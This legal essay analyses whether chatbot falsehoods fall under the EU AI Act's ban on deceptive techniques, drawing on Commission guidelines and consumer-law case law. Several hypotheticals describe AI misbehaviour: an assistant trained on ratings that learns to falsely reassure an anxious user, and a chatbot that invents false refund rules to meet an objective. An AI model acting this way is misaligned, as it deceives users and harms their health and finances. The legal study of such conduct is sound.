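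One false answer can be enough to establish a deceptive technique if it shows that the system is set up or disposed to mislead people in that way. This test resolves much of the disagreement. A bank that instructs its chatbot to call the fund guaranteed deploys a deceptive technique with the first customer, because the chatbot would tell the next one the same thing. An error that nobody can reproduce is not evidence of such a tendency.

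Stable errors are harder to classify. A chatbot that has the deposit rule wrong may tell every customer the same false thing, even though it was never rewarded for doing so. The Commission discusses a comparable problem under Article 5(1)(b), the neighbouring ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. It says that an AI system with an unintended bias against disadvantaged people does not automatically exploit them. But providers and deployers do exploit them if they know that the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant harm, and take no corrective measures. The Commission does not apply this reasoning to hallucination, but doing so seems natural. The bank's error would count as incidental only until the bank had read the complaints and left the chatbot running unchanged.

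### A wrong dose and a false voice

A father asks a general assistant how much fever medicine he may give his two-year-old, and the assistant invents a dose several times too high. The answer is probably not a deceptive technique if the provider has explained the assistant's limitations and built in safeguards, such as a referral to the package leaflet or a pharmacist, even though the false dose deceives the father and will influence what he does. The case is close to what the Commission treats as a typical hallucination. The assistant is not a health product, and the father does not deploy it in a health context by asking a question at home, because a private user is not a deployer.

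Small changes in the facts would weaken this conclusion. If the provider advertised the assistant as a source of medical advice, it would be hard to maintain that the system is not intended for health. The provider might also know from earlier complaints that the assistant regularly invents doses for children. Or the assistant might claim to have taken the dose from the leaflet without opening one. If it did this often, and users trusted it more as a result, an authority could argue that the false claim about its source was a technique, even if the dose itself was an error.

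Now a children's clinic offers parents a chatbot that gives another father the same wrong dose in the same words. Health is on the Commission's list of sensitive contexts, so the clinic and the company that built the chatbot cannot rely on the passage about hallucination. They can still argue that the model made the same kind of error as the general assistant, and that using it in a clinic cannot turn an error into a technique. The authority can answer that parents trust a clinic, that a wrong dose is a foreseeable danger there, and that the definition includes the mere effect of deceiving.

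The Commission's closest example is a well-being chatbot that leads users into dangerous habits, such as excessive sport without rest or water. It regards this chatbot as prohibited even if the provider did not intend the behaviour or the harm. But that chatbot does more than give wrong information, because it exploits the vulnerabilities of individual users. The example also assumes that the provider has not taken appropriate preventive measures. It is therefore doubtful that the ban would cover an isolated wrong dose from a carefully tested clinic chatbot. The authority would have a much stronger case if the clinic had just put its logo on a general model and let it answer questions about doses unchecked.

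The voice scam is the clearest of the three. In the Commission's example, a chatbot with a synthetic voice pretends to be a friend or relative of the victim and causes "scams and significant harms". It might call a woman, claim to be her grandson and ask her to transfer money. The fraud depends on the false statement about who is speaking, so that statement isn't incidental. The Commission adds that using AI to impersonate someone can show an objective to deceive if the victim is in fact deceived, so a single call can be enough.

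The ban applies to the fraudster who uses the model, whether the model "lies" or only plays a part that he wrote for it. It applies even if the manufacturer never imagined such a use, because it also covers unforeseeable misuse. The voice software supplier's responsibility depends on whether such misuse was reasonably likely and on what the supplier did to prevent it.

### Does the Act miss persuasion through plausible text?

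Li and colleagues think that Article 5(1)(a) misses most of the ways language models influence people. They write that the ban applies only to manipulation that is intentional, subliminal and appreciably harmful, and that "purposefully" implies a need for absolute proof of a manipulative purpose. They argue that models often influence people without any such purpose. A sycophantic answer or a shift in tone to suit the user can result from the way models generate text and respond to people. Fluent, confident text is persuasive whether or not it is sound. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4 out-persuaded human opponents in 64.4 percent of cases when it could tailor its arguments to the individual.

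This criticism goes too far as an account of how the Commission reads the Act. Subliminal techniques are one of three alternatives, and a deceptive technique need not be subliminal. Paragraphs 69 and 73 almost directly contradict the criticism about intent. The Commission writes that, whatever the provider intended, a system may learn to manipulate because its training data contain many examples of manipulation, or because manipulation can be a way of gaming training on human feedback. That is close to Li and colleagues' explanation of sycophancy. They also object that the Act cannot deal with answers that are accurate but misleading, but the definition in paragraph 70 explicitly covers misleading information.

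Li and colleagues' reading of the Act is harder to dismiss. "Purposefully" is in the Act's binding text, and the Commission's interpretation is not binding, so a court could still require more intent than the Commission does. The passage on hallucination also gives providers a way to avoid the ban that paragraphs 69 and 73 seem to rule out. If an authority adopted Li and colleagues' broad concept of hallucination, which includes sycophancy and oversimplification, this more lenient passage would cover much of the behaviour that worries them.

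The ban also does little about slow influence. Over many months, a chatbot might present one side of a political question more warmly than the other and leave its users with the impression that everyone agrees. There may be no false statement, no specific decision that a user would have made differently, and no significant harm to anyone in particular. Li and colleagues are probably right that the ban would not apply.

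Li and colleagues make a similar complaint about the rest of the Act. Its accuracy requirement covers only high-risk systems, so it usually doesn't apply to a general chatbot that answers a health question or summarises a legal document. The additional duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" depend largely on a model's scale, although a small model can mislead people just as well. The code of practice for these models lists risks such as cybercrime and election interference, but they say it leaves out hallucination, which they consider more pervasive.

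Only the legislators could extend the ban to such cases. In its first review of the list of prohibited practices, *Bericht gemäß Artikel 112 Absatz 1 der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), the European Commission says it would see a need for change only if a new or emerging AI practice undermined the Union's values or fundamental rights and was not covered by the current bans, and if other EU law also left a gap. Li and colleagues would say that persuasion through plausible text meets both conditions, because they find the same gap in EU data protection law and in the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission cautioned that its assessment could not be comprehensive, partly because the rules for enforcing the prohibitions would not apply until August 2026.

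## Whose intent counts, and what "purposefully" means

The doubts that Li and colleagues raise about intent depend on the meaning of "purposefully", which the Act does not define. Article 5(1)(a) lists "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" after subliminal techniques. If "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques and means that a human set out to deceive, the ban would cover a bank that orders its chatbot to lie, but not a chatbot that learned to lie in training.

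### One adverb and two adjectives

In "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", English grammar allows "purposefully" to modify both adjectives or only the first. Most people would apply "deliberately" to both adjectives in "deliberately false or misleading statements", but in "fully furnished or empty flats" they would apply "fully" only to "furnished", because "fully empty" is an odd way to describe a flat. Readers settle such cases by what makes sense, and "purposefully deceptive" does. The sentence's structure also favours applying the adverb to both. The noun "techniques" appears twice, once after "subliminal" and once after "manipulative or deceptive", so the drafters seem to have had two groups in mind, with "purposefully" introducing the second.

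Paragraph 63 of the European Commission's February 2025 text lists subliminal techniques, "purposefully manipulative techniques" and "deceptive techniques" as three separate groups, so "purposefully" applies only to manipulation. The Commission doesn't explain this grouping and elsewhere repeats the Act's wording, so it may have separated the groups only for neatness. But its definition of deceptive techniques in paragraph 70 includes those that merely have the effect of deceiving people, which would be odd if such techniques had to be purposeful. Franklin and colleagues had already divided the phrase the same way in 2023, when they proposed separate definitions of deceptive, subliminal and "purposefully manipulative" techniques.

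Recital 29 gives the Commission some support. The version reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* refers to "other manipulative or deceptive techniques" and omits "purposefully". A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

The other official languages have the same ambiguity. The French version has "techniques délibérément manipulatrices ou trompeuses", the German "absichtlich manipulative oder täuschende Techniken" and the Spanish "técnicas deliberadamente manipuladoras o engañosas". In each, the adverb comes directly before two adjectives that share a noun, so it can modify only the first adjective or both.

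The three versions help more with what the word means. In English, "purposefully" can describe something that has a purpose, whoever gave it that purpose. "Délibérément" and "deliberadamente" mean "deliberately", which suggests that somebody made a decision. "Absichtlich" means "intentionally", and German lawyers use the noun *Absicht* for a strict form of intent, where the person aims at the result. The wider term *Vorsatz* also covers results a person knowingly accepts.

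All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so the Court of Justice compares them, as it explained in *CILFIT* (1982), and does not let one version alone decide the meaning. *Stauder* (1969) concerned a programme that let people on welfare buy cheap butter. The German text required a coupon with the buyer's name on it, while other versions required only a coupon that the authorities could link to the buyer. A man objected to revealing his name to the shopkeeper, and the Court chose the less burdensome version because it was enough to achieve the programme's purpose. In *Bouchereau* (1977), the Court stated the general rule that where the versions differ, a court must interpret the provision by the purpose and general scheme of the rules it belongs to.

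The French, German and Spanish texts leave open how far "purposefully" extends, just as the English one does, so a court would have to turn to the purpose and scheme of the Act. The purpose favours a broad ban, since a person who acts on a false answer loses the same informed choice whether or not somebody planned it. Comparing the languages does, however, support reading the word "purposefully" itself as requiring intent. A court could hardly adopt a meaning that only the English word allows if the three other versions point to a deliberate act.

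### How the word entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 would not have covered a lying chatbot. According to Cohen (2023), it prohibited two kinds of manipulative system, those that deployed subliminal techniques and those that exploited vulnerabilities specific groups had because of their age or disability. A false statement in plain text is not subliminal, because the reader sees it. The ban on subliminal techniques also depended on purpose, since the system had to use them "in order to" materially distort somebody's behaviour. Cohen thought the approach badly designed for the threat of manipulative AI, and other critics found "subliminal" too narrow.

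On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted amendments that added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the subliminal ones and replaced "in order to" with "with the objective to or the effect of". Algolia's *Article 5*, an unofficial copy of the text on which the Parliament and the Council later provisionally agreed, contains both phrases, and the final Act keeps them with only small changes.

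The two changes are hard to reconcile, because the legislators made it easier to apply the ban to a company with no bad intentions when they added "effect", but seem to have made it harder when they added "purposefully". An authority can argue that the legislators deliberately dropped the purpose requirement when they removed "in order to". A provider can answer that they moved it to another part of the sentence.

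The provider's answer is plausible because "purposefully" and "effect" can each have a separate meaning under a strict reading. Suppose an online shop adds a false countdown ("offer ends in four minutes") to hurry its customers a little, and the countdown drives one compulsive buyer deep into debt. The shop used a manipulative technique on purpose but did not intend to change anyone's behaviour so drastically. "Purposefully" would describe the use of the technique, and "effect" would cover the unplanned result. The word "effect" alone therefore does not prove that the legislators wanted to prohibit unintended deception.

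Recital 29 reflects the same drafting history. The corresponding 2021 recital described systems that act with the intention of distorting behaviour, and said that this intention should not be presumed where the distortion came from factors outside the provider's control. The final recital refers to the objective or the effect, but keeps a version of the warning against presuming intention. A provider could cite that warning as a sign that intention still matters. The recital then states that the provider or deployer need not have intended to cause significant harm.

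### The Commission's reading

The bank might intend to deceive its customers about the deposit guarantee, to make them buy the fund, or even to make them lose money. The European Commission requires none of these intentions, but its reasons are stronger for some than for others.

The Commission's position on harm is its most secure. In paragraph 67, it writes that neither the provider, the deployer nor the system has to intend harm for the ban to apply, which agrees with Recital 29. A bank that only wanted to sell more funds could not defend itself by saying it had hoped they would do well.

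In paragraph 83, the Commission calls intent to change behaviour "a sufficient, but not a necessary, condition". This follows fairly directly from the word "effect" in Article 5(1)(a).

The Commission reads the ban most broadly on the use of the technique. Under paragraph 69, the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending them to, and paragraph 73 extends this to deception. The Commission bases this on the fact that the Act prohibits systems that deploy certain techniques or show a specific manipulative behaviour. It concludes that the system itself may deploy the technique, rather than the provider or deployer who designed or used it. The grammar of Article 5(1)(a) fits this reading, since the AI system is the subject of the verb "deploys". The word "effect" cannot support it, because in the Act that word refers to the distortion of behaviour.

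To deploy techniques "purposefully" by itself, a system needs an objective of its own. The Commission relies on the Act's definition of an AI system, under which a system may pursue "explicit or implicit objectives". In paragraph 82, it says the objective to distort behaviour may belong to the provider, the deployer, or the system itself. An explicit objective is one that somebody has programmed or written down, while an implicit one has to be inferred from the system's training and behaviour. If a company trains a companion chatbot on how long people keep talking to it, holding their attention becomes an objective of the chatbot, even if no engineer wrote that instruction.

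The Commission distinguishes this objective from the system's "intended purpose", which is defined as the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Few companies would list deception there. A provider therefore cannot refute a charge of deception by producing a manual that describes a helpful customer assistant.

An authority is supposed to infer the objective from the system's design, so it doesn't need a written statement of intent from the company. In the Commission's example, a chatbot flashes brief visual cues and plays inaudible signals to push people into harmful financial decisions. The Commission finds an objective to distort behaviour because these features are "objectively" aimed at influencing what people buy.

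This is straightforward for flashing images, which have hardly any other use in a chatbot, but less so for behaviour that a model has learned. Observers may disagree about whether a chatbot's objective is to please its users, comfort them or mislead them, and all three descriptions may fit the same conversations. The Commission offers no method for choosing between them.

### Does the word still do any work?

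A critic could argue that the Commission's reading leaves the word "purposefully" in the Act without effect. Under that reading, no human has to intend the harm, the distortion or the technique. The adverb may not even apply to deception. Courts generally assume that legislators choose their words for a reason, so the reading is open to attack.

Li and colleagues read "purposefully" literally, as requiring "absolute proof of manipulative purpose". Since they think that models often manipulate without anyone intending it, they conclude that such systems are highly likely to fall outside the ban. They regard this as a defect of the Act, so they are not arguing on behalf of the companies that would benefit.

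The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, takes the opposite view in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. It concludes that the ban "applies even when there is no intention of manipulation", and treats the addition of "effect" as a deliberate extension of the Commission's 2021 proposal. However, the report largely summarises the Guidelines, so its conclusion is not independent support for the Commission. The Future of Privacy Forum also warns that the conditions for the ban set a high threshold and include some highly subjective elements.

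"Absolute proof" is an exaggeration even if the Act does require human intent. Courts and authorities routinely infer intent from circumstances, such as a system prompt or a company's decision to ignore complaints. But Li and colleagues' more important point, that there would be nothing to infer where no human had the purpose, remains.

The Commission's best reply is that "purposefully" describes how a technique works rather than the provider's state of mind. In paragraph 67, the Commission defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. Suppose the online shop bought its false countdown as part of a website template, and the owner has never noticed that the clock restarts whenever someone reloads the page. The countdown still serves to hurry customers, so it is purposefully manipulative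 in this sense even though the owner has no such purpose.

Under this reading, "purposefully" still narrows the ban, though less than its ordinary meaning suggests, because the Commission contrasts purposeful manipulation with manipulation that is "merely incidental". For example, a navigation app that speaks in a calm voice may make a nervous driver overconfident, but nothing in the app works towards that result. The argument is weakest in the Act's other language versions. One can call a countdown purposeful without thinking of anyone in particular, but calling it *absichtlich* ("intentional"), the word in the German text, sounds strained.

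The scope of the adverb and its meaning are separate problems, and they combine in the following way for a deception that no human intended:

| | The adverb applies to manipulation only | The adverb applies to deception too |
|---|---|---|
| It requires a human purpose | Can be a deceptive technique | Cannot be one |
| It describes how the technique works | Can be a deceptive technique | Can be one if the deception serves an objective of the system |

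A provider has to win both arguments to escape the ban on this ground, while the authority needs to win only one. The Commission's position is therefore stronger for false statements than for manipulation without falsehood, where "purposefully" clearly applies and only its meaning is in dispute. A court could still side with the provider on both points, but it would have to hold that the natural reading of "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" covers both adjectives, that "deliberately" in the other languages has its usual meaning, and that a company facing such a heavy fine should get the benefit of the doubt.

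The rules on fines are an argument against that result. Article 99(7) requires authorities setting a fine to consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, so the legislators evidently thought that companies could break the Act through carelessness. The requirement also applies to fines for other breaches of the Act, so it does not settle the meaning of "purposefully" in Article 5. But it would be surprising if authorities had to consider whether a breach of the ban was negligent when only intentional breaches were possible.

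There is little practice to draw on so far. When the Commission consulted the member states in 2025 for its first review of the prohibitions, their representatives repeatedly pointed out that they lacked practical experience and concrete cases (*Rapport adopté en application de l'article 112, paragraphe 1*, 2026, in French).

### A shop that denies refunds

EU consumer law lets people return most things they buy online within fourteen days, without giving a reason. A furniture shop writes in its chatbot's system prompt that discounted items are excluded from this right, although its manager knows they are not. A customer who wants to return an 1,800-euro sofa asks the chatbot, believes the answer and keeps the sofa.

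Both camps would agree about this case. The shop presented false information through its chatbot so that customers would give up their claims, and the system prompt is written proof of that purpose, which should satisfy Li and colleagues. It does not matter that the shop only wanted to protect its revenue, because the ban does not require intent to harm. Whether the model "knew" the true rule is also irrelevant, since the purpose was the shop's. The ban would still require significant harm, and losing the price of a sofa might not be enough.

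The purpose here is the deployer's. The company that supplied the chatbot had no part in the instruction, so it would probably not be responsible. It would face its own legal risk if it advertised the chatbot as a way to discourage refunds.

Now suppose the manager writes only "keep refunds to a minimum". The chatbot finds, or has learned elsewhere, that customers stop asking for refunds once it falsely tells them they have no right to one. The manager wanted fewer refunds and never thought about how the chatbot would achieve this. If "purposefully" requires a human who means to deceive, the shop can argue that the deception was not purposeful, although an authority might well suspect that such a manager does not much care about the method. Under the Commission's reading, that argument fails because the false statement serves an objective the manager gave the chatbot.

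In a third version, the manager honestly believes that reduced items are excluded. The customers receive the same false answer and give up the same right, but nobody has tried to deceive them. The strict reading would clear the shop. The Commission's definition of deceptive techniques might not, because under it the effect of deceiving people is enough. The answer also looks more like a purposeful technique than a random error does, because the shop wanted customers to act on it. The manager's mistake would be a much weaker excuse once a customer had quoted the law to the shop and the shop had kept the instruction.

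### A model that learns to reassure people

Suppose a company trains a general assistant on users' ratings of its answers. People who are worried about their health tend to rate calming answers highly, so over many rounds of training the assistant learns to give them. A woman writes that she is frightened because a mole on her arm has changed shape, and the assistant tells her that this is normal and she need not see a doctor. A changing mole can be a sign of skin cancer, so the answer is false and potentially dangerous.

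Training on ratings tends to make chatbots people-pleasing, and a user's fear can make this worse. Li and colleagues report that emotionally loaded questions, such as ones expressing anxiety, can push a model towards disinformation or excessive reassurance.

The engineers wanted satisfied users and chose a way to measure satisfaction. Nobody at the company wanted to mislead this woman. If "purposefully" covers deception and requires human purpose, the ban does not apply. Evidence that the company had seen the problem in its own tests would help the authority, but perhaps not enough. Someone who releases a product knowing that it sometimes misleads people has accepted that result without aiming at it, which is the difference between the German *Vorsatz* and *Absicht*.

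The case is close to the Commission's account of systems that learn to deceive because deception improves their performance. The assistant's implicit objective is a high rating, and false reassurance is a way to get one. The answer comforts the woman only if she believes it, so her false belief is a means to the rating, not just a side effect.

The company could still say that the assistant has learned a bedside manner, and that the wrong answer about the mole was an ordinary medical error. Most health worries turn out to be groundless, so an assistant that reassures everyone will usually be right. Its training favours reassurance, whether true or false.

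An authority could test this by asking the assistant about the same mole in a calm tone and then in a frightened one. If the assistant advises the calm user to see a doctor but tells the frightened user not to bother, its answer depends on what the user wants to hear, and the company's explanation looks weak. If it gives both users the same wrong answer, the reward for reassurance probably did not cause the error.

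One member state asked the Commission whether chatbots that offer emotional support without qualifying as medical devices should count as high-risk systems. In its 2026 review, the Commission answered that the most harmful of them potentially fall under the bans in Article 5(1)(a) and (b). It did not make this conditional on what their providers intend, but a brief remark in a review is weak evidence of how it would treat a real case.

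### When carelessness is enough

The Commission's exception for "merely incidental" manipulation protects only providers that have taken suitable measures against likely significant harm. Whether a system manipulates people "purposefully" therefore depends partly on whether its provider took those measures. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the passage the same way and writes that the ban applies to unintended manipulation unless the result is incidental and the provider took appropriate measures.

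Suppose two companies train assistants on user ratings, and both assistants learn to reassure people falsely. The first company tests its assistant on health questions before release, notices the problem, changes the training and adds a referral to a doctor. A few bad answers still get through. The second company does not test. Neither intended to deceive anyone, and a user of either assistant may read the same false sentence. If an authority also applied the proviso for manipulation to deception, the first company would have a good defence and the second a poor one, because the first took more care.

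In law, negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. In paragraph 94, the European Commission takes a very similar approach to harm, asking whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen it and whether they took suitable measures. It wants authorities to judge this "on an objective basis", so a company cannot rely on its own low standards.

The test is still narrower than ordinary negligence. A careless provider does not breach Article 5(1)(a) merely because someone comes to harm. The system must also deploy a technique that distorts a decision. Losing the exception for incidental behaviour removes a defence but does not prove either element. False statements are more complicated because the Commission covers hallucination in a separate, softer passage, which mentions safeguards only as part of a typical case.

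A provider could object that carelessness is almost the opposite of purpose. A court that reads the ban narrowly, as the Commission recommends, might well refuse to treat carelessness as purpose. The provider could also point out that the legislators referred to missing safeguards in the two bans they added in 2026, but not in this one.

Data protection law suggests a compromise. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice had to decide whether an authority could fine a company under the General Data Protection Regulation without showing fault. That regulation also lists the intentional or negligent character of the infringement as a factor for fines. The Court held that a fine requires either intent or negligence. The Court also held that the authority need not show that the company's management took part in the infringement or knew about it, and that a company can be at fault without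 realising that its conduct is illegal, as long as it could not have been unaware of this.

If the Court treated the AI Act in the same way, an authority could not fine a provider that had taken all reasonable care, but it would not have to show that a manager wanted to deceive anyone. The furniture shop whose manager had misunderstood the refund rules would probably be at fault, since a business that sells online can be expected to know them. The company that never tested its assistant on health questions would probably be at fault too, because it could have discovered the false reassurance before the assistant gave it to the woman with the mole.

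## Whether the false statement changed a decision

The woman with the mole might have read the assistant's reassuring answer and gone to the doctor anyway. The answer would still have been false and dangerous, but it would not have changed what she did. A false belief is not enough for Article 5(1)(a), which also requires that the person's ability to decide be appreciably impaired and that they decide differently as a result.

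### One decisive falsehood

The European Commission describes appreciable impairment as a substantial reduction in a person's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions, which excludes minor or negligible effects (paragraph 78). An informed decision requires knowing and understanding the relevant information, including the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting the person's behaviour (paragraph 79).

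A provider could argue that a single false sentence doesn't impair anyone's ability to decide. The bank's customer is wrong about one fact, but she can still read, compare and calculate as well as before. On this view, the ban covers influences that disturb how a person thinks, such as hidden cues or emotional dependence.

The argument is weak, because the Act protects the ability to make an informed decision, and one false fact can impair that ability if the decision depends on it. If the customer cares most about not losing her savings, the guarantee is what she most needs to know about the fund. While she is wrong about it, she cannot properly compare the fund with a savings account, however clearly she thinks. If the chatbot had instead given the wrong year for the fund's launch, her ability to choose would hardly have suffered.

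The Act does not define "decision", but the term probably includes deciding to do nothing, since the Commission also refers to people behaving in a way they otherwise would not have. The woman who stays at home because of the assistant's answer has made a choice about her health, as the furniture shop's customer did about the sofa when he kept it.

Changing someone's opinion is probably not enough. The Commission mentions "opinion- and belief-formation" in its account of impairment, but the Act still requires a decision. If a chatbot falsely convinces a voter that a minister took bribes, the condition is met only if that belief affects, or is likely to affect, what the voter does.

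### What the person would have done otherwise

Suppose the bank's customer had already chosen the fund and asked about the guarantee only as a last check. She would have bought the fund without the chatbot, but a correct answer from it would have changed her mind. Whether the false answer changed her decision depends on which of these two situations an authority compares it with.

In paragraph 72, the Commission refers to behaviour that would not have occurred without exposure to the AI system or its content. By that comparison, the false answer did not change the customer's behaviour. The Act's wording points the other way, because it concerns a person's ability to make an informed decision, and an informed customer would have known that the guarantee did not cover the fund.

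When the user asked because the answer mattered, it makes more sense to compare their decision with the one they would have made given the correct answer. If the comparison were with no answer at all, the ban would miss much of sycophancy, which often consists of confirming what people already intend to do. If the chatbot could honestly have said only that it did not know, the comparison should be with that reply, and the authority would have to ask whether the user would have looked for the answer elsewhere.

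### What the Act borrows from consumer law

The AI Act's description of material distortion comes almost word for word from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005, the EU's general ban on misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers. The Commission calls the directive a possible "source of inspiration" for the ban on deceptive AI. Authorities can therefore draw on two decades of case law, although the directive covers only traders' dealings with consumers and the AI Act protects everyone.

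The judgment closest to the case of a lying chatbot is *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013). In March 2008, an Italian supermarket advertised a laptop at a promotional price, but a customer who went to the shop during the promotion found that it was not available. The Italian competition authority, the AGCM, fined the companies behind the offer, and they appealed. An Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether false information is enough to make a practice misleading, or whether it must also be likely to change a consumer's decision. The Italian and German versions of the directive seemed to allow the first reading, while the English, French and Spanish versions supported the second.

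The Court of Justice chose the second reading, so a false advertisement that is unlikely to affect any consumer's decision is not misleading under the directive. But it defined "transactional decision" broadly enough to include the decision to enter the shop. By analogy, a person who opens an account or books an appointment because of a chatbot's false answer has made a decision, even if a more important one comes later. But small decisions will seldom lead to significant harm, so this broad definition matters less under the AI Act.

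The Commission cites *Trento Sviluppo* to show that even accurate information can mislead, although the dispute was about something else. *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016) is a better example. A Danish company advertised television subscriptions for 99 kroner a month. As the law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *ECJ clarifies UCPD issues in Canal Digital case*, customers also had to pay 389 kroner every six months for a card, and the advertisements showed this charge less prominently or left it out. On these figures, a subscription cost about 164 kroner a month.

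In *Canal Digital Danmark*, the Court of Justice held that splitting a price and highlighting one part is misleading if it is likely to give the average consumer a false impression of a good deal and change their decision. The Danish court had to check whether this was likely in the case before it. According to the wording reproduced in IPPT's *Dividing subscription fees into monthly and six-monthly components*, the time limits of a television commercial do not matter when a court decides whether the practice is a misleading action. Similarly, a chatbot's provider would be unlikely to succeed by arguing that users like short answers, at least where the short answer creates a false impression about something important.

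Leaving out a detail does not always impair a decision. In a case about computers sold with pre-installed software, the Court of Justice held that consumers could still make an informed decision even though the seller did not state the price of each program. Similarly, a chatbot that leaves some details out of its description of a fund may not distort anyone's choice.

### Is a likely effect enough?

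Under the directive, a practice only has to be likely to change a consumer's behaviour, and nobody has to prove that it did. The Commission applies the same approach to AI, writing in paragraph 84 that the effects on behaviour need not have fully materialised. An authority needs sufficient indication that they are likely, based on an objective assessment of the circumstances, existing scientific knowledge and methods, and information about the system's effect on people in real life.

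This makes enforcement easier. If the bank's chatbot has told hundreds of customers that the guarantee covers the fund, the authority can ask whether such an answer is likely to make people buy the fund. It does not have to find out what each customer would have done otherwise.

A provider could argue that an authority must prove at least one changed decision. The directive expressly covers practices that distort behaviour or are "likely" to do so. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act uses "reasonably likely" only for the harm, and describes the distortion as "causing" people to take a different decision. The provider could argue that the legislators copied the directive's definition but deliberately left out the part about likely effects.

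The Commission's reading is still the better one. Article 5 forbids placing a prohibited system on the market, which a provider can do before anyone has used it. When harm is only likely, the decision that would lead to it has usually not been taken yet either. If the authority had to wait for a changed decision, it could rarely stop a dangerous system in time. And if a system's objective is to distort behaviour, the Act does not require it to succeed.

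### The average person

The effect of a false statement depends on who reads it. EU consumer law uses as its benchmark an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect. This benchmark takes social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. The Commission adapts it to AI in paragraph 81, under which authorities should ask whether a system that affects a group is likely to appreciably impair the decisions of an average individual in that group.

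An authority has to judge how a typical user would react, and the Commission has advised authorities that apply the directive to use behavioural research and other data for this. The test is not statistical, so an authority does not have to show that a certain percentage of users would have believed the chatbot.

The Court of Justice explained the average consumer benchmark in *Compass Banca* (2024). An Italian bank offered people a personal loan together with insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority (AGCM) found that many customers thought they had to take it to get the loan. The authority wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures and fined the bank 4.7 million euros. The Italian Council of State asked the Court whether the law should stop treating the average consumer as the perfectly rational *homo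 economicus* of economic theory (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*).

The Court avoided the term *homo economicus* but accepted that cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) can impair an average consumer's decisions. Someone must still "duly establish" that the practice can materially distort a reasonable person's behaviour in the particular circumstances; a risk of bias is not enough. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this threshold rather high and expect national courts to apply it differently.

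The threshold is easier to meet for plain false statements than for subtler manipulation. A careful person with no particular bias will believe a plausible false answer about the deposit guarantee if it comes from the bank. A chatbot that flatters its users before recommending a product relies more on bias, so an authority would need better evidence of its effect.

*Compass Banca* also helps determine what users should know. According to *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on a European consumer law blog, the Court held that "reasonably well-informed" refers to information that any consumer can be presumed to know, not information specific to the transaction. An authority can therefore assume that the average user knows that chatbots sometimes make mistakes, but not that she knows whether the guarantee covers this fund, because that is what she was trying to find out.

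The benchmark offers less protection to unusually trusting people. Hinrichs and De Hert note that a practice is not unfair under the directive if it distorts the behaviour only of consumers who are less cautious than average. If a chatbot jokes that the moon landing entitles every saver to a free house, and one user believes it and resigns from his job, his belief alone would not show that the answer was likely to deceive an average person.

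The AI Act is more flexible here, since it also protects "a person". The Commission allows authorities to consider specific individuals when the average person's perspective is difficult or ineffective to apply, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised or the harm affects a vulnerable group. Almost every conversation with a chatbot is somewhat personal, so if this exception were read broadly, the average-person test would rarely apply. Authorities could sensibly use that test when the chatbot gives everyone much the same false answer, and consider the individual when it adapts the falsehood to what the user has revealed. If a man tells a chatbot that he is lonely and afraid of losing it, and it invents a reason why he must pay for a subscription that day, his own situation matters more than an average user's.

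### Users who have read the warning

Many chatbots display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes". A provider could argue that a reasonably circumspect user who has read it will check anything important, so a false answer cannot appreciably impair her decision. The Court of Justice has accepted that people's attention varies with the kind of product. The bank's customer was about to invest her savings, so one would expect her to be more careful than when she asks for a recipe.

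But a general notice doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and if most of them are right, she has no obvious reason to doubt this one. *Canal Digital* also suggests that a true statement does not necessarily correct the false impression that a more prominent statement creates. The Danish advertisements that mentioned the card charge at least included the missing fact, whereas a notice under a chat window doesn't include the correct answer.

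It also matters where the user could have checked the answer. A careful person who asked a general-purpose chatbot about her bank's fund might be expected to ask the bank as well, but this user had already asked the obvious source, the bank's own chatbot. A more specific warning would make a greater difference. If the chatbot had added that it could not confirm guarantees for individual products and had linked to the fund's information sheet, it would be harder to say that a reasonable customer relied on its answer alone.

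The effect of a warning is partly a factual question, which an authority or provider could test by giving one group the correct answer, a second group the false answer, and a third group the false answer with the warning. If the second group bought the fund more often than the first, the false answer changed decisions. If the third group bought it as often as the second, the warning did little.

### Lawful persuasion

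The Commission excludes lawful persuasion from the ban, so a chatbot may try to change people's minds in that way. Paragraph 128 describes lawful persuasion as presenting arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotions. A system that persuades lawfully is open about its objectives and how it works, gives people relevant and accurate information, and helps them evaluate it.

The bank's chatbot can therefore point out that the fund has earned more than a savings account in recent years, if this is true, and that inflation reduces the value of savings. The customer may buy the fund because of these arguments and regret it later. The chatbot has then changed her decision, but it has not impaired her ability to make it, as long as it has not hidden the risks.

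A false statement about an important fact cannot count as lawful persuasion in the Commission's sense, because the information is inaccurate. But the ban covers the statement only if all the other conditions are also met, so it does not cover a false claim that hardly influences anyone.

Parts of the Commission's description of persuasion are too idealistic to serve as a strict test. Paragraph 129 says that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties and benefits both. Much ordinary advertising would fail that test, although Recital 29 says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. For chatbots, a more useful test is whether the information is accurate.

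Consent can also affect whether a system impairs a user's decisions. The Commission's example is a language-learning system that openly uses subliminal techniques with the user's free and informed consent. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot to play a dishonest car dealer so that she can practise negotiating knows that its claims may be false, so they would not normally impair her decisions. The chatbot's lies could do so if it kept lying after she ended the game and asked about a real car.

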